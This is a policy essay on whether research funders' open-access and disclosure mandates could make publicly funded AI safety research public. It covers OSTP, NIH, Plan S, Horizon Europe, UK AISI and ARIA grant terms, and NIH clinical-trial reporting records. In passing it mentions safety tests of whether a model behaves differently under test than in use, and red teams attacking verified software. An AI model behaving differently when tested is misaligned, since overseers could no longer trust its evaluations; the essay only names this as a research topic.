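# Open-access mandates in public research funding as a template for AI safety research

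## What open-access mandates are and why they bear on AI safety research

An open-access mandate is a research funder's rule that papers from research it paid for must be free for anyone to read. Funders began to adopt such rules in the mid-2000s, and by September 2025 an international registry listed 148 funders with an open-access policy (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, *Funders' open access mandates*, 2026). Several large funders now ask for the data behind the papers as well. Funders usually set these rules in the award terms, the conditions a grantee accepts with the money. Governments also pay for research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and in principle they could use award terms to make its findings public.

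### How a study becomes a paper, and who pays to read it

A research group with a public grant carries out a study, writes it up and submits the manuscript to a journal. An editor sends it to other specialists for peer review, which is normally unpaid, and the authors revise the text until the editor accepts or rejects it. The accepted manuscript is the author's text after peer review but before the journal typesets it. The publisher then copy-edits and formats it and releases the final published article, which is the journal's authoritative copy. The two versions normally have the same scientific content, so a funder can require free access to the manuscript and still let the publisher sell the article.

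Traditionally, readers pay for access to research. Authors sign their copyright, or an exclusive licence, over to the publisher, which sells subscriptions, mostly to university libraries. In return, publishers manage peer review, curate the literature and lend papers the prestige of the journal's name, and learned societies spend part of their journal income on conferences and grants. But public money enters the system at several points, as Ambrose (2022) explains in *White House Moves to Make Federally Funded Research Free Upon Publication*. In the United States, federal agencies fund the research, grants sometimes cover publication costs, and libraries buy subscriptions partly out of the overhead that grants bring to a university. Taxpayers without a library login still face a paywall. Céspedes and colleagues found that about three-quarters of a set of nearly 29 million articles and reviews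 from 2009 onwards were closed to non-subscribers until 2020.

There are two main ways to make a paper free to read. In green open access, the journal keeps its paywall and the author deposits the accepted manuscript in a repository, an online archive that anyone can read for free. Publishers have often insisted on an embargo, a delay between a paper's publication and its free availability, so that libraries still have a reason to subscribe. In gold open access, the author or the author's institution pays the publisher an article processing charge to make the final article free on the journal's own site. Some journals that charge this fee are entirely open access. Hybrid journals sell subscriptions and also make single papers free for a fee, so a university may pay the same journal twice. A third model, diamond open access, charges neither readers nor authors, but few papers appear that way.

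An author who has signed away all rights to a manuscript cannot deposit it without the publisher's consent. Some funders therefore require rights retention, which means the author keeps enough copyright to post the accepted manuscript immediately, regardless of the journal's contract.

### Four mandates

The United States government's policy comes from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a White House office that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. OSTP prefers the term public access, which OSTP (2022) defines as the free availability of federally funded research materials, including data, to the public. In February 2013, Holdren (2013) issued the first government-wide instruction, *Increasing Access to the Results of Federally Funded Scientific Research*, which directed every agency that spent more than $100 million a year on research and development to draw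 up a public access plan. The guideline for papers was a 12-month embargo, though interested parties could petition for a different period in a particular field. Agencies also had to make researchers write data management plans or explain why long-term preservation of their data could not be justified.

Nine years later, every agency under that memo had a policy, and more than 8 million publications had become free to read. But Nelson (2022), then OSTP's acting head, called the embargo the main limitation of the 2013 policy in *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*. She recommended that all agencies that fund research, large or small, end it by 31 December 2025. Under her proposal, papers and their underlying data should be free in agency-designated repositories from the day of publication, with exceptions for data subject to legal, privacy, security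 or similar limits.

Both memos address agencies, so neither binds researchers until an agency writes the guidance into its own policy. The earlier Holdren memo "directs" agencies, while the Nelson memo only "recommends". Ambrose reported that OSTP did not directly answer whether the weaker wording lets agencies keep permitting embargoes. Most agencies have updated their policies anyway. On 4 May 2026, the open-access advocacy group SPARC listed 20 with updated policies in effect and nine without. The nine include the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both of which work on AI. Half of the 20 apply their rule for papers only to new awards, so papers from older grants are not covered.

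The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had a mandate before either memo. Since 2008, under an act of Congress, it has required grantees to send accepted manuscripts to PubMed Central, its free online repository. The original policy allowed an embargo of up to 12 months and added more than 1.5 million articles to the repository, according to the notice of its replacement, NIH's *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024). The new policy removes the embargo. The author deposits the manuscript when the journal accepts it, and NIH releases it on the day of publication. The policy covers manuscripts accepted from 1 July 2025, a start date NIH moved up from 31 December 2025.

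This rule applies even if NIH money paid for only part of the work, whatever the date of the award. It still applies after the grant ends, since papers often appear after the money has run out. It also covers peer-reviewed articles that don't report research findings, such as a description of an infrastructure project. The Becker Medical Library at Washington University in St. Louis tells its researchers that they can comply without paying a journal, because depositing the accepted manuscript is enough.

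NIH governs data through a separate policy, which it issued in October 2020 and put into force on 25 January 2023 (NIH, 2020). Applicants whose research will generate scientific data must submit a data management and sharing plan that states which data they will keep and share, where and when. Once NIH approves the plan, it becomes part of the award terms. Commenters had urged NIH to make sharing the default, with exceptions only for good reason. NIH decided against a uniform duty to share all data, reasoning that appropriate sharing varies by project, but said it expects researchers to "maximize" sharing. The policy goes further than those of most funders by covering data whether or not anyone publishes a paper from them.

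Twelve research funders launched Plan S in September 2018 under the name cOAlition S, which now has 28 members in Europe, North America, the Middle East, Africa and Australia. The coalition's *Guidance on the Implementation of Plan S* requires papers from grants under calls published since 1 January 2021 to be open access immediately on publication. They must carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the text if they credit the author. Authors can publish in an open-access journal, or publish in a subscription journal and deposit a copy in a repository. A third route was to publish under a "transformative arrangement", a deal meant to move subscription journals to open access. The coalition planned to stop funding these deals on 31 December 2024. Outside such deals, members will not pay fees to make individual articles open access in subscription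 journals. The author or the author's institution must keep copyright.

Plan S binds researchers only through its members, each of which writes the principles into its own grant agreements and chooses its own sanctions. It encourages data sharing but does not require it. Its sponsors have also become less sure that a mandate is enough. In November 2025, cOAlition S (2025) announced a strategy for 2026 to 2030 that commits it to reviewing the Plan S principles and extending its work "beyond mandates and funding conditions". The coalition judged that its members had largely achieved their initial aim, but that the spread of article processing charges and publisher contracts had raised costs and put poorer institutions and regions at a disadvantage.

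Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, includes its open-access mandate in each grantee's contract. The 1 June 2026 version of the model grant agreement requires grantees to deposit every peer-reviewed paper in a trusted repository by the day of publication, to give immediate open access to it, normally under a CC BY licence, and to retain the rights they need to do so (European Commission, 2026). They must also write and update a data management plan and open their data, though they may withhold data to protect legitimate interests, including commercial ones, if they justify this in the plan.

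A broader clause in the same agreement requires grantees to disseminate their results "as soon as feasible, in a publicly available format", subject to intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. This comes closer than anything else in the four cases to a general disclosure duty, an obligation to make results public whether or not there is a paper. In an emergency, the Commission can also require grantees to deposit any research output at once and open it to everyone, or at least license it on fair terms to those who need it to deal with the emergency, if the call for proposals includes this provision.

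### AI safety research and the dispute over disclosure

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Researchers develop safety methods, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They also test models, for instance to find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or whether it behaves differently under test than in use. The field's outputs include papers, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), datasets, code, and analyses of AI failures.

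People disagree about how much AI safety research should be public, for reasons that have little to do with the price of journals. Models built in similar ways tend to share weaknesses, so a developer that keeps a finding to itself may leave the users of other systems exposed. Outsiders also cannot check a company's claim that its model is safe if they cannot see the tests, and companies have the least reason to publicize failures of their own safeguards. But a working method for defeating a safeguard is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Publishing test questions can also make them less useful for research, because they lose their value if they end up in the next model's training data. Companies have commercial secrets to protect as well, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

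Two arguments for open-access mandates apply to AI safety research with little change. The first is that the public has paid for the research and should get the results. The second is that openness speeds up research on urgent problems. Nelson pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when publishers, governments and scientists opened up papers and data and, in her account, discovery sped up. She argued that research on cancer or climate change deserves the same treatment, and someone who thinks AI risks are pressing could argue the same for AI safety research. But the pandemic is weaker evidence for a mandate than it looks, because Nelson gave no measure of how much faster research went and described the sharing as voluntary. It may show that openness is worth having in a crisis, but not that a grant condition produces openness among people who would rather not share.

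Open-access mandates also address a different problem from the one in AI safety research. An ordinary mandate lets more people read a paper that its authors already want to publish. Many AI researchers post their papers free of charge without a mandate, often on the online archive arXiv, so a rule against paywalls would change little for those papers. AI safety research is missing evaluations that organisations run and then file away, and failed experiments that nobody writes up. Most mandates would not reach either, because they cover only published work.

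The way funders run open-access mandates may be a more useful model for AI safety research than the goal of free papers, which is of limited use. A funder has to decide what event triggers the duty (such as a journal's acceptance of a paper), what wording binds the grantee, where papers are deposited, how to check compliance, what the penalty is, how to budget for the costs and which exceptions to allow. A disclosure duty for safety results would require all of these decisions. NIH has required deposit since 2008, long enough to leave a record of how grantees behave when their funding requires them to make something public.

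The funders wrote these rules for academic science in general, without AI safety in mind. Where cOAlition S's new strategy discusses AI, it covers issues such as the use of CC BY papers to train models. Using the mandates as a template for AI safety is therefore an analogy, and it may hold for some parts of the mandates but not others. The question for each part is whether, and to what extent, a condition on public money can get safety results disclosed. Compliance with the existing mandates varies a good deal between funders, even though the mandates mostly ask for something researchers want to do anyway. A grant condition also binds only those who take the grant, so its value for AI safety depends first on how much of the research governments fund.

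## Public money in AI safety research and the disclosure terms it carries now

Two British public bodies fund AI safety research through grants and publish the terms. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organisation that tests AI models and funds outside researchers. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), issues the grant agreements. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research in many fields, including a programme called Safeguarded AI. DSIT's agreement does not require grantees to publish anything, while ARIA's latest call requires teams to publish the evidence for their security claims but lets them keep the software.

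### How much Britain spends, and on what

AISI leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 AISI named the first 60 grantees and put the total at £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It said then that a second round would open in the summer, but a later version of the programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI still expects to run other academic grants.

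Only part of the £27 million is public money. The coalition behind the fund includes UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the national research funder), ARIA, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. It also includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so governments can have supplied at most four-fifths. The announcement does not break down the rest.

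AISI has two other schemes. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 a project for work on problems such as AI-assisted cyber-attacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how AI failures could spread through financial markets, hospitals or energy grids. UK AISI's *Grants*, the web page for both schemes, tells future Challenge Fund recipients to expect progress reports and regular meetings but does not mention publication.

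ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*. The programme relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program will behave only as its specification allows. Such proofs used to take experts years to write, and ARIA is betting that AI can now write them quickly. A computer can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. An earlier call offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for projects that included AI assistants to help people write and review safety specifications.

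The newest call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. Between three and six "blue teams" will each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security-critical software and prove that it has certain properties. A single "red team" will receive £2 million to £3 million to attack that software. Much of this work is cybersecurity for targets such as remote-access software for power stations and other infrastructure, and only part of it concerns AI systems directly. One possible target is the software that runs AI models, where a flaw could let someone steal a model or read other customers' prompts. The call is large enough that including or excluding such work considerably changes any total of public spending on AI safety.

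The government may spend far more on its own testing than on grants to outsiders. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI, more than four times the total funding for the Alignment Project (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money is for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems. It is unclear from the announcement how much, if any, will become grants. Grant conditions do not apply to research that civil servants do themselves. If ministers want AISI's own results made public, they have to instruct AISI to publish them or ask Parliament to pass a law.

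### What grantees agree to

DSIT publishes a model agreement for the projects it funds itself under the Alignment Project. ARIA's grantees sign a standard agreement, and the 2026 call adds rules for blue teams. The ARIA entries below combine that call with version 1.6 of the standard agreement (ARIA, 2024).

| | DSIT grants in the Alignment Project | ARIA grants to blue teams |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | No duty to publish, but grantees can charge publishing costs to a research grant | No duty to publish in the clause on patenting and publication |
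| Code and data | No duty to release either | Teams must publish specifications and proof artefacts; ARIA can force the release of other software that goes unused |
| Ownership | Grantee owns the results; the government gets a free licence that extends to publication | Grantee owns the results and should seek commercial uses |
| Funder's role before publication | Depends on the project and on who pays for it | Grantee gives 30 days' notice where practicable, and at least 48 hours |
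| Reports to the funder | Monthly performance reports and a final report | Review with ARIA's staff after each eight-week cycle |
| Repayment of the whole grant | Possible after any breach that DSIT considers material | Possible after termination for a prohibited act or an unlawful subsidy |

None of the 30 clauses in DSIT's terms and conditions requires a grantee to publish a paper, release code or share data. The grantee owns everything it produces, so ownership doesn't prevent it from publishing. The government has an irrevocable licence to use the grantee's work, including reports, databases and inventions, for "supporting other projects". DSIT could therefore publish the material itself, but a grantee that objected could argue that a general release to the public goes beyond that purpose.

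The confidentiality clause is harder to interpret. Its definition of confidential information includes anything the two sides develop during the project, which would seem to cover the findings. But the grantee only has to keep secret the information that belongs to the government, so it can normally publish its own findings. It is less clear whether a grantee can publish findings it develops with AISI's staff. Such joint work is a realistic possibility, because AISI assigns an expert to each project and usually holds monthly calls with the grantee.

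At a webinar in August 2025, some applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish. UK AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and that applicants should check with the funder before releasing results. Another applicant asked how the programme would make its outputs accessible to the public. UK AISI pointed to "actionability", one of the criteria for choosing projects, and acknowledged that it had no specific measures to ensure access. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes that criterion as how findings will be "disseminated, shared with key stakeholders, and/or applied in practice", so an applicant who planned to brief two companies in private could satisfy it.

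Deciding case by case is useful when a project might uncover a new way to attack AI systems, and AISI does accept projects on new threats. But when a result never appears, outsiders have no published standard to hold anyone to.

DSIT could create a binding duty to publish without rewriting its standard terms, because each agreement has annexes that describe the funded work and list the measures DSIT will judge it by. If a grantee doesn't make satisfactory progress on those measures, DSIT can suspend payment or demand money back. If the annexes listed a public dataset, the grantee would be obliged to release it, much as NIH grantees are obliged to follow an approved data plan. UK AISI accepts papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as deliverables, but delivering something to AISI does not make it public. Whether a project carries any duty to publish therefore depends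 on what the grantee and AISI write into the annexes.

Such a promise could also expire too soon. DSIT's agreement lasts only as long as the funding, apart from provisions such as a right to audit grantees for seven years afterwards. AISI recommended that the projects it funds directly last four to six months. Few researchers can do a study, write it up and get it through peer review in that time, so the agreement would often end before a promised journal article could be published. NIH avoids this problem by applying its rule even to papers published after the grant ends.

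ARIA's 2026 call comes much closer to a disclosure duty. Blue teams must openly publish every specification (the exact statement of what the software should do) and every proof artefact (the files that let a computer check that it does so). ARIA explains that outsiders can trust a verified system only if they can inspect the claims and the evidence. The requirement applies even if nobody writes a paper or no journal accepts one.

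Teams keep ownership of the software and any tools they build along the way. But if a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying a verified system within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software under an open licence. This gives companies time to profit from their work and gives the public a claim on work that would otherwise go unused. ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026, so there is no record yet of whether teams comply or whether ARIA uses this power.

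Openness suits this kind of research. A proof that nobody can check is of little use to a customer, so a team has its own reasons to publish it. Publishing a specification is also less risky than publishing a way to defeat a safeguard. The rule would be harder to apply to work such as testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, where the evidence may itself be hazardous.

ARIA's programme contains a closer parallel to such tests. In each eight-week cycle, the red team spends a week trying to break every blue team's system, then writes a report on what it tried, what worked and how to reproduce any successful attack. ARIA hires the red team under a commercial service contract instead of a grant. The reports go to the blue teams and ARIA's staff. They must be clear enough to serve as an external record of how each system held up under attack, but the open-publication rule covers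 only specifications and proof artefacts, not these reports.

Apart from the special rule for blue teams, ARIA's terms tend to favour commercialisation. Under the October 2024 agreement, a grantee must notify ARIA before anyone publishes results so that the two can discuss filing a patent first, since publishing an invention before applying can forfeit the right to a patent. ARIA can ask for a delay under this clause but cannot veto publication. ARIA also requires grantees to store their results securely and keep records from which someone could reconstruct the project's main decisions and conclusions. This is not a duty to disclose either, but it would make one easier to enforce because a grantee could not plausibly claim that the evidence had gone missing.

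Some AI safety projects have disclosure duties under their funder's general rules. Horizon Europe's standard grant agreement requires a project on trustworthy AI to publish its papers open access and, more broadly, to disseminate its results. UKRI belongs to cOAlition S, so a project funded under its ordinary rules would have to make its papers free to read. In the United States, the bodies without an updated access policy in May 2026 included the Department of Defense, which contains the military research agency DARPA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

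### Who stays outside the terms

The companies that build the most advanced models do a lot of safety research with their own money, which they can do without signing a grant agreement. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in alignment and safety. It presented its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, the £5.6 million mentioned above, as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI also said in the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that its support for the project complements its internal alignment work.

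This division of labour limits what a grant condition can make public. Outside researchers can work on theory, on openly available models and on whatever else a company gives them access to. Tests of unreleased models and records of how a company's own safeguards failed mostly come from inside the company. Outsiders have the most trouble getting these results, and a condition on public grants would not make companies release them.

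Comparing total spending would show how large the untouched part is, but the total is hard to define because a company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety research and product development at the same time. One recent deal gives a sense of scale. HM Treasury is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models, several times the funding of the whole Alignment Project. The comparison is imperfect, because the lab works on biosecurity more than on the safety of AI, and the credits may cost the companies far less than their face value.

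In a programme with several funders, each project's terms depend on who pays for it. DSIT warns applicants that its coalition partners may issue separate agreements with different conditions. For example, Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's contribution. Two grantees in the same programme could therefore have different rights and duties when they publish. If the government added a disclosure duty to DSIT's agreement, the duty would apply to only part of the programme unless the other funders agreed to adopt it.

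Another difficulty is that a disclosure duty in the grant agreement would fall mainly on academics and charities, who have the least commercial reason to withhold results. UK AISI told applicants that universities and charities would typically receive grants, while companies might receive venture capital, in which an investor takes a share of the company. It added that projects with venture funding might face extra considerations around commercial or sensitive information. DSIT's own grants are only for non-commercial research, so its grantees have a weaker case for keeping secrets for business reasons.

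The government has considerable leverage over those grantees. Fewer than one in ten applicants to the Alignment Project received a grant, and AISI told applicants that the terms were typically not negotiable. DSIT could probably require grantees to publish and still have plenty of good proposals to choose from. It would have much less leverage over a large AI company, which could simply decline because even the maximum grant of about £1 million would be a small sum to it.

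Many projects fall between these extremes because a university works with a company. DSIT's grantees must report any third-party contribution to a project's costs, and DSIT can refuse to let them accept it. DSIT could therefore reject company money that came with a right to block publication, although the agreement does not require it to.

Disclosure terms are harder to apply to a grantee's collaborators. AISI signs its funding agreement only with the host organisation, which makes its own arrangements with collaborators. If a company's employee co-authors a paper with a university grantee, the company is not a party to the agreement. The government's licence covers material produced by the grantee and its representatives, who include employees and consultants but would not ordinarily include an independent partner. The university could therefore publish its analysis while the company withheld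 the logs used in it.

ARIA requires grantees to hold subcontractors to terms that protect ARIA at least as well as the grantees' own terms do. Anyone who acquires the rights to a result also takes on the obligations attached to it. The requirement to notify ARIA covers publication by any person, including a company partner. These clauses mainly protect patents and ARIA's other interests, but a funder could use similar clauses to extend a disclosure duty to everyone who works on a project.

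NIH's mandate does not need such a chain, because it covers a paper even if NIH paid for only part of the work. Joint authors share a single manuscript, and once one of them deposits it, everyone can read it. But data and code may be stored on the servers of a partner that never took public money, and the university cannot release them if it has no copy.

### What a duty would add to existing habits

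The value of a disclosure duty also depends on how much grantees would publish without one. Academic researchers already have reason to publish because papers help them get jobs and promotions. The Alignment Project adds another reason, since UK AISI asks applicants to list five relevant outputs by themselves and their collaborators, which may include published papers and preprints (manuscripts posted online, usually before peer review). Patents and products also count, so keeping research secret does not disqualify an applicant, but having nothing public to link to is a disadvantage.

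In its 2026 call, ARIA based its argument for a £20 million programme partly on findings that were free to read. To show that AI can write verified software, ARIA cited a preprint by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, who had tested AI models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. To show that AI helps attackers, ARIA cited web pages by the AI company Anthropic, which reported that one of its models had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In this second case, a public funder relied on information that a company had chosen to release. These few citations cannot show how open the field is as a whole, because unpublished findings cannot be cited.

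Among its first 60 projects, UK AISI highlighted one led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, which applies the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. The work is likely to produce mainly theory papers, which economists would want to publish anyway, so a duty to make papers free would change little.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, that is meant to make the outcome of training more predictable. They plan to find out whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether it helps to steer models towards safer behaviour. They have good reason to announce a success, but a failure would be harder to publish and do less for their careers, even though other groups would benefit from knowing about it before they spent money on the same idea. DSIT's standard terms would not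 require anyone to report the failure publicly.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The system also tracks the sources of information from the web and how far to trust it. A paper could describe the design, but other researchers would need code and data to test whether the checking component catches errors. An open-access mandate for papers would not cover that code and data.

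For the Alignment Project, much of the missing information will already exist in writing. Every grantee must submit a final report on its findings and outcomes, which the programme's staff review to see whether the project delivered what it promised. The report should include failed experiments, even those never submitted to a journal. Outsiders can use the Freedom of Information Act to request the reports DSIT holds, but under the agreement DSIT decides whether an exemption applies, and people are unlikely to request a report on an experiment they don't know about.

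## What sets the duty off: a paper, a dataset or a result

In most open-access mandates, a paper triggers the duty to disclose. Once a journal accepts or publishes a paper, the author has to make it free to read, but these mandates don't require anyone to publish. A grantee who abandons a disappointing study or keeps a finding private can therefore still comply. Some funders have chosen other triggers, such as the end of a grant or the completion of a clinical trial, which can cover work that never becomes a paper.

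### Rules that start from a paper

In the 2022 OSTP memo, Nelson asked agencies to open up all "peer-reviewed scholarly publications" that result from federally funded research. Her definition always includes research articles in scholarly journals. It "may include" peer-reviewed book chapters, editorials and conference papers, and OSTP leaves agencies to decide how they implement the memo. Whether an agency includes conference papers matters more in AI than in medicine, because computer scientists publish much of their work in conference proceedings. An agency that covered only journal articles would leave out many AI papers, although plenty of those are already free online.

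NIH's public access policy applies when a journal accepts a manuscript, so its reach depends on what counts as a journal. NIH counts any title in the journals section of the National Library of Medicine's catalogue. Other titles qualify if they meet the requirements for an ISSN (the serial number that identifies a periodical), appear over time under a common title, collect articles by different authors and are meant to continue indefinitely. These could include an annual series of conference proceedings but not a one-off workshop volume. The policy does not cover technical reports, blog posts or preprints that researchers never submit to a journal.

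NIH lets grantees spend grant money on publishing work outside journals, as long as the costs are reasonable. It will not pay for a service such as peer review if nothing is made public as a result. The public access policy does not require researchers to publish outside journals.

Publication also triggers the duty under Plan S and under Horizon Europe's clause on papers. The Horizon Europe clause covers peer-reviewed scientific publications and is not limited to journals, so a peer-reviewed conference paper would count. Grantees must also use the repository to tell readers about any other outputs, tools or instruments needed to validate a paper's conclusions, but they can meet this requirement without providing the tools themselves.

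A paper is a convenient trigger for a funder because it has a date and named authors, usually acknowledges who paid for the work, and can be looked up by a librarian. The funder does not have to judge whether the research was worth disclosing, because the authors and the journal have already decided that it was. But the researchers control whether there is a paper at all. If a university's industrial partner dislikes a result, the two can agree not to submit it anywhere, and this breaks no open-access mandate.

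### Data and findings without a paper

NIH's data policy is broader. It defines scientific data as recorded factual material good enough to validate and replicate findings, "regardless of whether the data are used to support scholarly publications". Some commenters asked NIH to mention null results, where researchers do not find the effect they were looking for. NIH replied that its definition already covered the data behind null results. It acknowledged that important research may never be published, often because the results did not support the hypothesis, and argued that the underlying data still matter for accountability.

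NIH's final policy says researchers should share data by the time of the associated publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first. The draft had said only that sharing should be timely, and commenters asked for an outer limit. If a paper is published in the second year of a grant, researchers should share the data behind it then and the remaining data by the end of the award. If a paper appears after the award has ended, its data should already be public.

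The policy still leaves a good deal unshared. Researchers have to share only what their approved data management and sharing plans cover. The definition of data also excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses, which may hold the only record of an idea that failed early. Because the policy covers only data, a researcher could deposit a file of AI models' answers without ever stating that a safety method had failed. A reader would have to redo the analysis to find out, assuming the file was usable.

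Nelson went less far than NIH had, setting a deadline only for the data behind peer-reviewed papers. She asked agencies to develop their own "approaches and timelines" for other data, and assigned a committee of federal agencies to identify what they should consider.

Horizon Europe's general duty to disseminate results is broader still. The European Commission's model grant agreement, *HE MGA* (2026), defines results as "any tangible or intangible effect of the action", including data, know-how and information in any form ("action" means a funded project). A null result is information that the project produced, so on an ordinary reading the duty covers it, even if nobody has written a paper.

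The duty is broad but loosely defined. Grantees must act "as soon as feasible", with no fixed deadline, and the clause does not specify how much detail they must provide. Project partners can also delay a release. A grantee that wants to release results must normally give the others 15 days' notice, and any of them can object if it can show that the release would significantly harm its legitimate interests. The results then stay private until the grantee takes steps to protect those interests. An AI company in a consortium might use this procedure to hold back a finding about its own model, though it would need to show such harm, and embarrassment alone might not be enough.

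### The record of a duty to report results

Clinical trials offer the closest test of whether grantees would obey a duty to disclose results, which is hard to judge from wording alone. US law requires whoever is responsible for a trial to submit its results to ClinicalTrials.gov, the National Library of Medicine's public registry, within one year of the trial's estimated or actual completion, whichever is earlier. The law covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and devices, except for the earliest phase of testing. In 2016 NIH extended the expectation to every trial it funds. Applicants must submit a plan for meeting it, and the award terms make the plan binding.

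Completing the trial triggers the duty, so it applies even if the treatment didn't work or no journal is interested. Researchers submit a structured summary instead of an article. It gives the number of people who started and finished the trial, their characteristics at the start, the outcomes with a statistical analysis, and any adverse events. Library staff check the summary for apparent errors before NIH posts it.

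In *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), the Office of Inspector General at HHS, NIH's parent department, examined how well this worked. The auditors compared the due dates and submission dates for all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. NIH's own scientists had run half of the trials, and universities, hospitals and other outside institutions had run the rest.

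| Results | Trials by NIH's own scientists | Trials by outside institutions | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Submitted late | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Not submitted | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Just under half of the trials met the deadline, and about a third had reported nothing by the time of the audit. The outside institutions, which are the better guide to how a grant condition works, did worse, with more than half of their trials having no results in the database. NIH did not cause the delays, since it posted every set of results within 30 days of receiving it.

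NIH pursued its own scientists much more actively than the outside institutions it funded. It began reminding its scientists about six months before the deadline and sent notices to 15 of the 16 who then missed the deadline. Outside institutions got no advance reminders. Of the 21 that reported late or not at all, only one received a notice from NIH's central grants policy office, and that institution submitted its results 299 days late. This difference may explain why NIH's own scientists were often late but usually reported in the end, though people also have other reasons to comply with an employer.

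NIH could have enforced the duty more strongly than it did. Where the law applies, an agency must verify that a grantee has reported a completed trial before releasing the rest of the grant or a future one. An NIH official told the auditors that the office did not restrict funding because that would stop money to the entire institution, and that it preferred to work with university staff. Of the 37 parties that had not complied, 21 began a new NIH-funded trial before reporting the old one.

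The reporting system caused some of the trouble. Researchers complained that the database required results in a different format from the one they had used to propose the trial, that it was hard to use, and that new entries could overwrite old ones. These problems could delay even a willing researcher, and penalties would not fix them.

When the auditors checked again on 28 February 2022, researchers had submitted results for 14 of the 25 trials that had been missing them. Another trial no longer counted because it had never recruited anyone. That left 10 of 71 trials, or 14%, with nothing submitted. The auditors were still working, so the prospect of a critical report may have prompted some of the submissions.

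NIH accepted the auditors' recommendations to improve its procedures, take enforcement action and help researchers with the difficulties they faced. It described an automated check of grantees' trial records whenever an institution files a progress report, with the next award held until the institution complies. In January 2022 it issued rules for its own scientists, with penalties up to dismissal, and it told the auditors that everyone due to report since then had done so. On 15 March 2023, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed all of its recommendations as implemented.

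Later figures show that nearly all trials report eventually, but most still miss the deadline. NIH analysed 530 funded trials with results due in fiscal years 2020 to 2022 and found that 96% had submitted results but only 37% had done so on time, according to CenterWatch's *NIH Considers Increased Enforcement as Two-Thirds of Trials Miss Reporting Deadlines*. These figures don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison with the audit, because NIH did the counting itself, the group of trials is about seven times as large and the periods overlap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined NIH's trial reporting too. Its report reused the inspector general's figures instead of adding new ones, according to TranspariMED, which campaigns for the reporting of trial results.

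The trial record is therefore better on reporting results at all than on reporting them on time. A similar delay would matter a great deal in AI. If a team had a year to report that a safeguard had failed and missed the deadline by 299 days, the company might well have replaced the model before anyone read the report.

Clinical trials are easier to regulate than AI experiments. Researchers register a trial's completion date and planned outcomes in the same database that later holds its results, so an auditor can see which results are missing. An AI researcher may run hundreds of small experiments in a week, many only to find a bug or choose a setting, and nobody would want a public report on each one. A funder that copied the trial rule would first have to decide what counts as a result.

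### Reports that only the funder sees

Many grantees, including DSIT's, already have to describe unpublished work in reports to their funder. These reports are usually due at the end of a reporting period or of the grant, so the duty applies even when the project has produced no papers.

Horizon Europe ties the duty to report to payment. Grantees request the final payment by filing a report with a financial part and a technical part. The technical part gives an overview of how they carried out the project. The Commission pays the balance only if it approves the report. If the report does not meet the requirements, the Commission can suspend the payment deadline, and it can terminate the grant if the project's coordinator breaches the reporting duties. This gives the Commission more leverage over the report than over a paper that may appear years after the last payment. Under the grant agreement,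 though, approval does not mean the Commission accepts the contents as complete or correct.

Submitting a report to a funder does not publish it, but the funder can publish it if it has the rights. The Commission takes a permanent licence to publish the non-sensitive material it receives from grantees, including project deliverables and summaries written for the public. Grantees must also give EU institutions free access to their results for non-commercial use in policymaking. NIH includes an outcomes section in RePORTER, its public database of the research it funds.

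Publishing final reports would make null results public with little extra work, since grantees have to write the reports anyway. But they write them to satisfy a funder, which gives them a reason to play down what went wrong. They might be even vaguer if they expected competitors to read the reports.

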